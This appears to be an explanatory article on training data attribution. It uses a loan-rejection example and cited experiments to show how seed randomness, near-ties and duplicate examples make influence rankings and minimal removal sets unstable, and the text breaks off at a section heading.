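# Why the set of influential training examples can change with the random seed

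## Explaining a prediction by naming training examples

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. For example, it might explain that a filter marked an email as spam largely because of forty particular emails in the training set. Other kinds of explanation point to parts of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image, or to components inside the network.

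Suppose a lender trains a neural network on 50,000 old loan files, and the network rejects an applicant. When the applicant asks why, an analyst names twelve of the files and claims that the network would have approved the loan if the lender had left them out. The applicant finds that three of the twelve record the wrong outcome, and objects. The lender then retrains the network on the same 50,000 files with the same code. The new network is just as accurate and also rejects the applicant, but this time the analyst repeats the search and finds eleven files, only two of which were among the original twelve.

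The two lists can differ even if nobody made a mistake. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, and the software generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. A training run is one execution of the training procedure with one dataset and one seed, and the lender's two runs had different seeds. Whether the second list discredits the first depends on what the applicant wanted to know and on what it means to call a training example "responsible".

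### Influence

The usual meaning is counterfactual. The influence of a training example is the change in a model's output on some test case, the query, when someone removes the example from the training data or gives it a different weight. Leave-one-out influence is the most literal version. Train on everything and record the loss on the query (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), then retrain without example $z_i$, record the loss again, and subtract:

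$$I(z_i, q) = L(q;\theta_{\setminus i}) - L(q;\theta)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $\theta$ are the weights after training on all the data, and $\theta_{\setminus i}$ are the weights after training without $z_i$. A positive value means that removing $z_i$ raised the loss, so the example was helping.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate the idea with second-hand chairs. Four chairs weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm high. A straight line fitted to all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a fifth chair that weighs 10 kg and is actually 100 cm high. Without the 3 kg chair, the line predicts exactly 100 cm, so that chair has a negative influence on this query. Repeating the calculation gives the same result, because these points have only one least-squares line. Training a neural network has no such guarantee, and K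 and Søgaard's definition of influence for networks requires retraining to start from the same random initial weights.

Leave-one-out influence also takes a lot of computation, since the lender would need 50,000 further training runs to get it for every file. Attribution methods avoid this by estimating influence without retraining for every example.

### Methods that estimate influence

Five of these methods appear repeatedly in the comparisons between seeds. Most of them use gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example, $\nabla_\theta L$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest.

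Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to neural networks. The method works out how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more or less, and then how that shift would change the loss on the query. The estimated effect of removing $z_i$ from $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta)$$

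where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl, with the weights at the bottom. Neural network losses have many valleys, and users commonly add a damping term to $H$ so that they can invert it at all. Koh and Liang nevertheless reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a small image network. Their "actual" changes, though, came from continuing to train the finished network without the example, which is a gentler test than starting again from scratch.

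TracIn (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*) credits a training example with the change in the query's loss each time the optimiser takes a step on that example. If each step uses a single example, the credits add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the run. Replaying every step is impractical, so the practical version uses saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It scores training example $z_i$ for query $q$ as $\sum_k \eta_k \nabla L(w_k, z_i)\cdot\nabla L(w_k, q)$, where $w_k$ is the weights at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the step size. In a footnote, Pruthi and colleagues call this "in a sense" an improvement on the ideal version, because it ignores the order in which one particular run visited the data, which would differ in another run.

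The representer point method (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) splits a network's score for a class into a sum with one term per training example. Each term is the similarity between the example and the query in the last hidden layer, multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the loss on that example still changes with the network's output. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. The split is exact when the last layer has a penalty on large weights and training has reached a stationary point, but it takes the learned features as given. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the method as numerically more stable than influence functions but counts its dependence on the final layer alone as a drawback.

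The gradient dot product and the gradient cosine are simpler still. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) asked how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. To first order, the change is proportional to the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. Later comparisons, including *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023), use gradients of the loss instead. The dot product of loss gradients is the influence-function formula without the Hessian, and TracIn is a weighted sum of these dot products over the checkpoints.

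### Checking the estimates

People often judge an attribution method by looking at the examples it ranks highest and asking whether they resemble the query. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, consider that subjective and unreliable, because two images can look alike without one having much effect on the model's answer to the other. They propose the linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For every subset, add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. Then compare the sums with what the models actually did:

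$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

The output $f$ may be the loss on the query or some other number, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and an LDS near 0 means that the scores don't help predict that order. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate the LDS.

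The LDS has limitations that matter for the loan case. It assumes that the effects of examples add up. It also ignores scale. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the LDS, but an analyst who used the multiplied scores to calculate how many files to remove to flip the rejection would be badly wrong. Finally, $f$ depends on the seed as well as on the subset, but Park and colleagues note in a footnote that they treat it as fixed in the definition to keep the notation simple.

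### From scores to a set

An attribution method gives every training example a number. An applicant cannot read 50,000 numbers, so the analyst has to reduce them to a short list, and can do this in more than one way.

The simplest is to keep the $k$ highest-ranked examples. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of language models, reads the ten top-ranked sentences in this way to see what supports a model's factual knowledge. In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of those sentences contained only single entities relevant to the fact, and only 19% contained the entities together, which is where one would expect the knowledge to come from. Lists of this kind serve mainly for debugging. Koh and Liang built a case with hospital records: they removed 20 of the 24 young children from a training set of 20,000 patients, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model began to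 misjudge children. For one misjudged child, the influence scores of those four stood 30 to 40 times above the next highest. (The model was a logistic regression, which has a single best solution.)

Ranking training examples by influence also helps find bad data. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of a tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. Another reason to search is that someone may have poisoned the data deliberately. Koh and Liang showed that when only the top layer of a network was trained, an imperceptible change to one training image could flip the classification of 335 out of 591 test images, each attacked separately.

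Removing the $k$ examples in a top-$k$ list may not change the prediction. K and Søgaard describe two neighbouring training points that together hold a decision boundary in place. The boundary shifts completely if both are removed but hardly moves if only one is, because the other still holds it. Each point therefore has a leave-one-out influence near zero, and both would appear near the bottom of a ranking by that measure.

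The analyst meant the twelve files to be something stronger, a minimal removal set, which is a smallest set of training examples whose removal before training flips the prediction. The margin is a number that is positive while the model favours its original class for the query and negative once it favours another, so removing the set has to push the margin below zero. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) proposes using such sets to contest decisions. For example, a student given a poor grade by an automated essay marker could argue that the few marked essays behind the grade should not have been in the training data. In a real case, the paper's classifier labelled a favourable film review as negative, and its algorithm found that removing a single training review, a hostile one that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have corrected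 the error. The size of the set is also a rough measure of how fragile a prediction is.

Yang and colleagues caution that, even without randomness in training, several distinct sets may each flip the same prediction. The lender's twelve files are one minimal removal set, perhaps of many. *Datamodels* (2022) uses a related notion, the data support, which is the smallest set whose removal makes retrained classifiers misclassify the query on average. An individual classifier retrained without that set may therefore still classify the query correctly.

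An explanation might also name a set of training examples that is sufficient to produce the prediction. This set is the hardest of the three to define, and the careful definitions come from related problems. For input features, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a subset sufficient if the average prediction stays close to the original when the subset is held fixed and the other features vary at random. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) deals with worked examples in a language model's prompt and looks for a subset that is enough for correct answers and contains no unnecessary examples. It acknowledges that its strict definition would require searching all possible subsets.

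Sufficiency becomes trivial if it is applied to training data without care. A network trained on one rejected loan file will probably reject everybody, so any rejected file "suffices". A more useful requirement is that the prediction hold whenever the training set contains the chosen subset, whichever other original examples it includes. The analogous condition in the 2024 work on features is called super-sufficiency. Any set whose removal flips the prediction must then contain at least one member of every such subset, because otherwise a whole subset would remain and the prediction would stand. An applicant contesting a rejection would look for a set whose removal flips it, while the lender would rather show a sufficient subset, as a kind of precedent.

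### What the seed controls

The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, and therefore which examples share a batch, the small group that the optimiser processes in one step. If the procedure uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step, the seed determines which ones. It also determines the random crops and flips in data augmentation, which alters training images slightly each time the network processes them. The seed does not affect batch size or learning rate, which the developer chooses.

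Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied these sources separately in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, training pools of 100 networks in which only the initial weights, only the batch order or only the dropout changed. Networks of nearly equal accuracy still disagreed about individual cases, and changes in the initial weights often produced more disagreement than the other two. Both networks rejected the loan applicant, but for some applicants the decision itself would change with the seed.

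Removing a training example generally changes the order of the remaining ones, even with the same seed. Shuffling 49,999 files doesn't usually give the same order as shuffling 50,000 and leaving one out, so the batches change as well. Leaving the example in place and multiplying its loss by zero avoids this. Nguyen and colleagues remove examples this way, and *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also represents removal by a zero weight.

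Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different networks. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ in its last digits from $a+(b+c)$. If the second run adds the partial sums in a different order, its weights differ very slightly after one step, and the gap can grow over thousands of steps. Different hardware or a new version of a software library can also cause such differences. Most training software offers deterministic settings that remove some of this variation, but they usually slow training down.

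### Two questions about one set

Write $f(S,s)$ for the margin on the query after training on dataset $S$ with seed $s$. Let $R$ be the twelve files and $s_0$ the seed of the network that rejected the applicant. One can then ask what the twelve files did to this particular network:

$$f(S,s_0)-f(S\setminus R,\,s_0)$$

or what they do to the lender's training procedure on average over seeds:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(S,s)-f(S\setminus R,\,s)\big]$$

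Single-run attribution addresses the first question. It holds all the randomness fixed and studies how this one model would have differed if the training data had been different. The second quantity, the expected influence of the set, belongs to distributional attribution, which more generally studies how the distribution of outcomes over seeds depends on the data. The two quantities can differ in size and even in sign. Each list may be right about its own network even if neither describes the average well.

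In Ilyas and Engstrom's view, earlier methods could only predict how a training procedure would behave on average, while people often ask about one specific model. They also point out that averaging accurate single-run answers over many seeds gives the average answer. The single-run answers cannot be recovered from that average. Nguyen and colleagues mention a mixed case, in which the existing model stays fixed and the model trained without the example is a random draw. An outside auditor who retrains without knowing the original seed is in this position, so the difference the auditor measures combines the effect of the data with the effect of the new seed.

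The applicant has a claim to the single-run answer, because one network made the decision. But that answer helps the applicant less than it seems to. If nearly every other seed would have led to a rejection with or without the twelve files, the lender can reply that the list records an accident of one run. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's records lead to unfair decisions needs the average over seeds. So does anyone who sets a price on data, since it would be odd to pay a supplier more because of a lucky seed. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists data pricing as a use of attribution, along with governance, auditing and debugging.

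To find out why the deployed network fails on a certain input, or whether poisoned files caused a past failure, a developer has to measure influence on that particular network. A developer deciding which files to delete before the next run needs the average influence across seeds. K and Søgaard, who found that rankings changed widely from seed to seed, argue that an example flagged as mislabelled should be likely to harm other models as well. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced an earlier model need not be the right ones to show the model next.

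## Why theory predicts that the set will change

Someone who knows all of the lender's 50,000 files but not the seed can't predict exactly how a newly trained network will treat the applicant. The same limit applies to any attribution method that works from the data alone.

### The part of the error that comes from the seed

Let $g(S)$ be a method's prediction of the margin after training on dataset $S$, and let $\bar f(S)=\mathbb{E}_s[f(S,s)]$ be the average of the actual margin over seeds. The seed is not an input to $g$, so $g(S)$ is a single number, while $f(S,s)$ varies from run to run. The error in one run is

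$$g(S)-f(S,s)=\big[g(S)-\bar f(S)\big]+\big[\bar f(S)-f(S,s)\big]$$

Now square both sides and average over seeds. The bracket with $g(S)$ in it is the same for every seed, and the other bracket averages to zero, so their product averages to zero as well. Only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(g(S)-f(S,s))^2\big]=\big(g(S)-\bar f(S)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_s\big(f(S,s)\big)$$

Ilyas and Engstrom, who set out this split, call the squared difference the reducible error and the variance the irreducible error. A method can reduce the squared difference to zero by predicting the average exactly, but it can't reduce the variance, which doesn't depend on $g$. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the variance as "unattributable" to data.

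Suppose the margin for rejecting the applicant follows a bell curve over seeds, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A perfect method would predict 0.3 and still typically miss by about 0.4. In about 23% of runs, the margin would be negative and the network would approve the applicant with all 50,000 files in place.

This matters for a minimal removal set because the set has to overcome the margin of a particular run. If that margin is 0.7, the removed files must together contribute more than 0.7, but if it is 0.1, one or two files may be enough. The size of the problem in practice depends on the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance of an output between seeds divided by its variance between training subsets. Researchers have measured this ratio in removal experiments.

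An influence is the difference between two margins, and its noise depends on how the analyst chooses the seeds. If the run with the files $R$ and the run without them have independent seeds, the two variances add. With a standard deviation of 0.4 in each run, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.57, so the analyst would struggle to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 from a single pair of runs. If both runs have the same seed, the variance of the difference is

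$$\mathrm{Var}_s f(S,s)+\mathrm{Var}_s f(S\setminus R,s)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(f(S,s),\,f(S\setminus R,s)\big)$$

A shift cancels out if it affects the runs with and without an example equally, but the cancellation is usually incomplete. K and Søgaard point out that if an example first appears at step $k$, removing it changes the weights at every later step, so the two runs drift apart even though they started from the same weights. Single-run attribution sets the irreducible error to zero by fixing all the randomness, but its answer then applies only to that run.

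### Near-ties

An analyst who lists the highest-ranked files relies on the order of their scores, and noise can easily reverse the order of two scores that lie close together. Suppose that file 17 has an influence of 0.5 on average over seeds and file 802 has an influence of 0.4, so the true gap is $d=0.1$. In any one run, each measured influence also contains a random error. Let the two errors be independent and follow bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma=0.2$. The measured gap is $d$ plus the difference between the errors. The variances of independent errors add, so the measured gap has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma^2}=\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 0.28. The order reverses when the measured gap falls below zero, which happens with probability

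$$P(\text{reversal})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With these numbers the probability is about 36%. The chance that two separate runs disagree with each other about the order is higher, at $2\times0.36\times0.64$, or about 46%, which is close to a coin toss.

Averaging the scores from $M$ runs divides the standard deviation of each error by $\sqrt{M}$, so the probability becomes $\Phi(-d\sqrt{M}/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$. It falls to about 6% with 20 runs and below 5% with 22. The number of runs needed to get below 5% grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 would require about 2,200 runs. If the gap is zero, the probability stays at 50% however many runs are averaged.

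Near-ties make a long ranking least reliable at the top. Suppose the true influences of the 50,000 files follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.45, and the noise again has standard deviation 0.2. The correlation between the scores from two runs is then $0.45^2/(0.45^2+0.2^2)$, or about 0.84. Despite this high correlation, the two lists of the top twelve files would share only about three files (the lender's lists shared two), because many files have true influences close to the cut-off and small errors determine which of them make the list.

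Real influences don't have to follow a bell curve. In Koh and Liang's hospital example, the four children who mattered scored 30 to 40 times higher than anyone else, so moderate noise would not push them off the list. The noise is also only assumed to follow a bell curve. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, found it hard to say anything exact about the noise distribution even in about the simplest case, a linear regression with one input that starts from a random weight and processes all the data at every step. The errors may not be independent either. If the errors for two similar files rise and fall together, they partly cancel in the comparison, and a reversal becomes less likely. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the 36% falls to about 31%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it rises to about 39%.

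Wang and Jia study an example's value to a model's overall accuracy rather than its influence on one query, but near-ties have the same effect on both. They define a safety margin, the largest disturbance to the accuracy scores that cannot reverse the order of any two clearly distinct examples. Two examples are clearly distinct if swapping one for the other changes the true accuracy by at least $\tau$, on average, at every size of training subset. For leave-one-out values, the safety margin is at most $\tau$, however large the dataset. It is so small because the model trained on everything cancels out when two leave-one-out values are compared. Their order therefore depends on just two retrained models, one without each example, and no averaging reduces the noise. In Wang and Jia's test with CIFAR-10 photographs, the variation between seeds was larger than the leave-one-out values.

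### Redundant examples

Redundant training examples make a removal set ambiguous even without noise. When two neighbouring points together determine a boundary, each greatly reduces the other's leave-one-out influence, and exact copies can reduce it to zero. *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it. Removing one of two copies doesn't change this classifier.

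The same thing happens with groups of points. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a toy dataset of eight points in clusters, where one cluster is a single point and the others have several members. Removing one member of a larger cluster does not move the decision boundary, so each of those seven points has a leave-one-out value of zero. Only the isolated point has a non-zero value. An analyst relying on these values would conclude that the other seven points are irrelevant, although deleting a whole cluster could change the classifier a great deal.

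Attribution methods that don't retrain the model differ in how they score copies of a training example. As K and Søgaard observe, the checkpoint version of TracIn, the representer point method and the gradient products all give similar scores to examples that are close together. The ideal version of TracIn may give a higher score to whichever copy came first, since less loss remains for the later one to reduce. The seed determines the order of the data, so the seed alone can determine which of two exact copies ranks higher. The true gap between them is zero, so averaging over more runs will never produce a reliable order.

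Adding up individual influences can also mislead when there are no copies. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows this for ordinary linear regression, where the fitted line has an exact formula and doesn't depend on the seed. In one constructed example, the most influential pair is two nearby points with high leverage, meaning that their inputs lie far from the others and so they pull strongly on the line. If only one is removed, the other keeps the line roughly in place, so removing both has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls this amplification. The two points with the largest individual effects, which have large errors, have less effect as a pair. In an example of the opposite problem, cancellation, the two points with the largest individual effects have less effect together than one of them has alone.

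An exact search would avoid these problems by testing sets directly, but the lender's data contain about $5\times10^{47}$ different sets of twelve files. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, call the general problem intractable and note that many practical methods add up individual scores and take the top of the ranking. Near-duplicates then fill the list, because each gets full credit for their joint contribution. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) measured the effect in a related task, choosing good training examples from a pool of 5,000 images. Networks trained on the images with the best individual influence scores did worse on held-out data than networks trained on a random choice, and the paper attributes this to redundancy in the selected images.

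Tailor and colleagues propose scoring a whole subset by how much the uncertainty about the query would grow if the subset were missing. This score is hard to optimise, so in practice they measure how much the subset alone would reduce the uncertainty, and they build the subset one example at a time. Once the subset contains an example, a near-copy of it adds less, so the subset becomes more varied.

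Whether variety is desirable depends on the purpose of the list. A varied list summarizes the evidence behind a prediction better, and it suits a lender who wants to show a sufficient subset. An applicant who wants to flip the prediction has to remove both copies, and a list with only one may fail. However, Tailor and colleagues report competitive results when they remove their selected subsets and retrain, so the problem need not be severe on ordinary datasets.

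### A worked example

A small artificial model makes it possible to check every removal set by hand. Let the training set contain four examples that matter for the query: $a$, its duplicate $a'$, $b$ and $c$. The margin starts at −0.7. It rises by 0.5 if $a$ or $a'$ is present (having both adds nothing further), by 0.3 if $b$ is present and by 0.3 if $c$ is present. The seed adds an offset $u$. In symbols, with each bracket equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

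$$f = 0.5\,[a \text{ or } a'] + 0.3\,[b] + 0.3\,[c] - 0.7 + u$$

With all four examples present, the margin is $0.4+u$. Three training runs with offsets $u$ of −0.15, 0 and +0.15 all have positive margins, so they make the same prediction. The table shows the margin after each removal, and a negative margin means that the prediction has flipped.

| Removed before training | $u=-0.15$ | $u=0$ | $u=+0.15$ |
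|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| $a$ alone, or $a'$ alone | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| $b$ alone, or $c$ alone | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| one of $a,a'$ and one of $b,c$ | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| $a$ and $a'$ | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| $b$ and $c$ | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

At offset 0, no single removal flips the prediction, but removing either of two pairs does, so the minimal removal sets are $\{a,a'\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. These sets have no member in common, and reporting only one would be correct but incomplete. At offset −0.15, the margin starts smaller and removing $b$ or $c$ alone flips the prediction, so the minimal removal sets are $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$. At offset +0.15, removing $\{a,a'\}$ leaves a margin of 0.05, so $\{b,c\}$ is the only minimal removal set.

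The smallest set therefore has two members in some runs and one in another. Its membership also changes, since $a$ belongs to a smallest set at offset 0 but to none at the other two offsets. Two sets tie for smallest at offsets −0.15 and 0, while only one is smallest at +0.15.

Yet each example has the same influence in all three runs, because the offset cancels when the margins are subtracted. Removing $a$ or $a'$ alone never changes the margin, and removing $b$ or $c$ alone always lowers it by 0.3. Someone who compared rankings between the runs would find perfect agreement and might conclude that the explanation was stable, even though the minimal removal sets differ. The sets differ because the seed changes how far the margin has to fall, and the ranking doesn't include that distance.

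Some sets also flip the prediction in more runs than others. Removing $\{b,c\}$ flips it in all three runs, removing $\{a,a'\}$ in two, and removing $\{b\}$ in one. At offset −0.15, $\{b,c\}$ isn't minimal because removing $b$ alone is enough, but that leaves the margin at only −0.05, and a seed with a slightly higher offset would undo the flip. Searching for the smallest possible set tends to leave the margin this close to zero, because the search stops as soon as the margin changes sign. An applicant who expects the lender to retrain with a new seed may be better off with a somewhat larger set.

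Removing examples in order of their individual influence until the prediction flips would miss one of the answers. Leave-one-out influence ranks $b$ and $c$ first, so this method would find $\{b,c\}$ at offset 0 but never $\{a,a'\}$. The Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over training subsets of all sizes, gives duplicates more credit. It splits the 0.5 equally between $a$ and $a'$, so they get 0.25 each, while $b$ and $c$ get 0.3 each. $b$ and $c$ therefore still rank first, even though each can flip the prediction alone only when the offset is low.

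Besides adding an offset, a real seed can change which features of the loan files the network learns to rely on, and therefore which files matter. Suppose that the offset is 0 in two runs, but $b$ contributes 0.45 and $c$ contributes 0.15 in the first, and the reverse in the second. The only minimal removal set is then $\{b\}$ in the first run and $\{c\}$ in the second. Averaged over the two runs, $b$ and $c$ each contribute 0.3, as before, and removing either one alone leaves an average margin of 0.10. The analyst could not tell from the expected influence of $b$ that $b$ had been decisive in one of the runs.

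### When training has a single solution

The seed doesn't affect which examples are influential if the training loss is strictly convex and every run reaches its minimum. A loss is strictly convex if, between any two different settings of the weights, it lies below the straight line joining its values at those settings. Such a loss can't have two minima, because if two settings both had the lowest loss, the loss halfway between them would be lower still. Runs that reach the minimum therefore end with the same weights, whatever their initial weights and data order. Each leave-one-out influence is then a fixed number, with zero variance between seeds.

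Yang and colleagues searched for minimal removal sets in this setting. Their classifiers are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty guarantees a unique minimum. They warn that with a random training method such as stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, the seed may affect which examples are in the set.

Convexity does not guarantee a unique solution unless it is strict. For example, a linear regression with more weights than examples has infinitely many perfect fits, and the initial weights determine which one training reaches. Even when the solution is unique, the result still depends somewhat on the seed if the optimiser stops before converging, so a set that pushes the margin only just below zero may not work with another seed.

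A unique model can still have several minimal removal sets, as in the worked example at offset 0. The set an analyst reports may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of files in a database.

The set also depends on the search method. Yang and colleagues compared a simple algorithm, which adds up estimated influences from the top of the ranking, with an iterative one, which updates the weights as if the set were already gone and then looks for a smaller set inside it. For essay grading with word counts as input, the simple algorithm found sets of 352 essays on average, and the iterative one found sets of 134. Both were applied to the same models, so the difference comes entirely from the search. A reported set may therefore be much larger than the smallest one even when nothing in training is random.

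K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out influence makes sense as a gold standard only for convex problems, where training has an identifiable optimum. That is a little too strong, because the influence is still well defined for a neural network if all the randomness stays fixed. But it then describes one run and can't serve as a standard for others.

### An analogy from the ranking of input features

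A related argument concerns input features, such as an applicant's income, and applies to training examples only by analogy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can change which of two correlated features the model relies on more. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more, a stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features.

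The proof uses two such features and two models that rank them in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. That order contradicts one of the models, so the ranking isn't faithful. The preprint gives the example of a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings, each could be the main reason for a decision about half the time, so the reason the lender gives a rejected applicant would change with the seed. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which feature-based explanations changed with the initial weights and the order of the training data.

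The logic of the proof doesn't depend on the ranked items being features, but we must show separately that retraining produces opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues derive this from a symmetry between correlated features. Exact copies in a training set have a similar symmetry. Swapping the names of $a$ and $a'$ changes nothing about a training procedure that shuffles its data at random, so if a run gives the two different scores, each is equally likely to have the higher one. The symmetry is only approximate for loan files that are similar but not identical. The theorem also concerns rankings, and a minimal removal set is not a ranking, since three runs with identical influences had different sets.

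Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. They average over many models and report correlated features as tied. The equivalent for training data would be to report $a$ and $a'$ as a group with a joint influence of 0.5, without saying which mattered more.

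## Experiments that compare rankings across seeds

How much real rankings change depends on the network, the data and the attribution method. Researchers can measure the change directly by training the same network several times with different seeds and comparing the lists. K and Søgaard made an early systematic comparison in 2021, covering leave-one-out influence, influence functions, both versions of TracIn, representer points, the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine.

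### Overlap between lists of handwritten characters

K and Søgaard trained small image networks on two easy tasks. One was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The other was to tell the letter A from the letter B, using about 800 images from CoMNIST, a similar collection of letters. The networks classified 95 to 100% of images correctly. Each experiment changed either the initial weights, the order of the data or the batch size, and kept everything else the same. (The developer chooses the batch size, so changing it doesn't test the seed, but a lender could easily change it between two versions of a network.)

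For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with two networks and compared the scores. They did this for all six pairs of networks from four seeds and averaged the results over the pairs and test images. One measure was the top-$k$ overlap, with $k$ set to a tenth of the training set, or 100 images for MNIST.

Two unrelated lists also share a few members by chance. If the second list of 100 were drawn at random from the 1,000 images, each image on the first list would have a one-in-ten chance of appearing on it, so the lists would share ten images on average. For lists of $k$ examples drawn from $n$ training examples, the overlap expected by chance is $k/n$. The table gives the overlap as a percentage, and the value expected by chance is 10% for every entry.

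| Method | Initial weights: MNIST | CoMNIST | Data order: MNIST | CoMNIST | Batch size: MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 18.8 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 27.4 | 13.2 |
| Influence functions | 26.1 | 26.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 29.7 | 28.9 |
| TracIn, ideal version | 55.3 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 22.3 | – | – |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 55.8 | 63.0 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 68.3 |
| Representer points | 62.5 | 63.7 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 69.5 |
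| Gradient dot product | 59.1 | 63.4 | 81.6 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Gradient cosine | 55.4 | 34.6 | 71.2 | 50.3 | 72.3 | 43.0 |

Lists based on leave-one-out influence, which other methods try to estimate, agree least across seeds. On the letters, they agree hardly more than random lists. Near-ties probably explain much of this. A network that gets almost every letter right will usually still do so when one training image is left out, so most true influences are close to zero and small differences between runs determine the order.

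Influence functions do only a little better. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly, so the instability doesn't come from approximating the inverse, but they found that small changes to the damping term changed the scores a lot. The ideal version of TracIn follows the steps of a single run, so it is especially sensitive to the order of the data. Its overlap on MNIST is 19%, compared with 79% for the checkpoint version. For the checkpoint version, representer points and both gradient products, changing the initial weights changes the lists more than changing the data order does.

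Differences of a few percentage points in the table mean little, because the six pairs come from only four networks and are not independent: each network belongs to three pairs. As a baseline for a later experiment on averaging, K and Søgaard also compared 50 pairs of networks that differed in both initial weights and data order. The overlap for leave-one-out influence was again low, at 17.5% and 10.3%. Several other overlaps on MNIST were five to seven points higher than in the table, although changing both the initial weights and the data order should not make the lists agree more.

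An overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. The lender's two lists shared two files out of twelve, or 17%, close to the 18.8% for leave-one-out influence on MNIST. Two random lists of twelve files out of 50,000 would overlap by 0.024% on average. The lender's lists therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, but they are still nearly useless to an applicant who wants to know which files to dispute.

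### High correlations with different lists

K and Søgaard also report correlations between the full sets of scores, which can be high even when the overlaps are low. On the letters with changed initial weights, the gradient cosine scores have a correlation of 0.96 between runs but an overlap of only 34.6%.

The two classes probably cause most of this gap. For a query that shows an A, training images of A tend to have a cosine near 1 and images of B a cosine near −1. Two runs that agree only on the class of each image would therefore have almost perfectly correlated scores. Their rank correlation would be 0.75 even if the order within each class were random. The top tenth would be a random draw from half of the data, so two lists would overlap by 20%, rather than the 10% expected from random draws from all the data. Compared with 20%, an overlap of 34.6% indicates only modest agreement about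 which images of A matter.

Influence functions show the reverse, with correlations near zero but an overlap of about 26%. This could happen if the same images received large scores in every run but the signs of the scores sometimes flipped. Some pairs of lists might then share half their members and others almost none, while positive and negative correlations cancelled out in the average. An average overlap should therefore be reported along with how much it varies between pairs of runs and between queries.

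### Influence as a random variable

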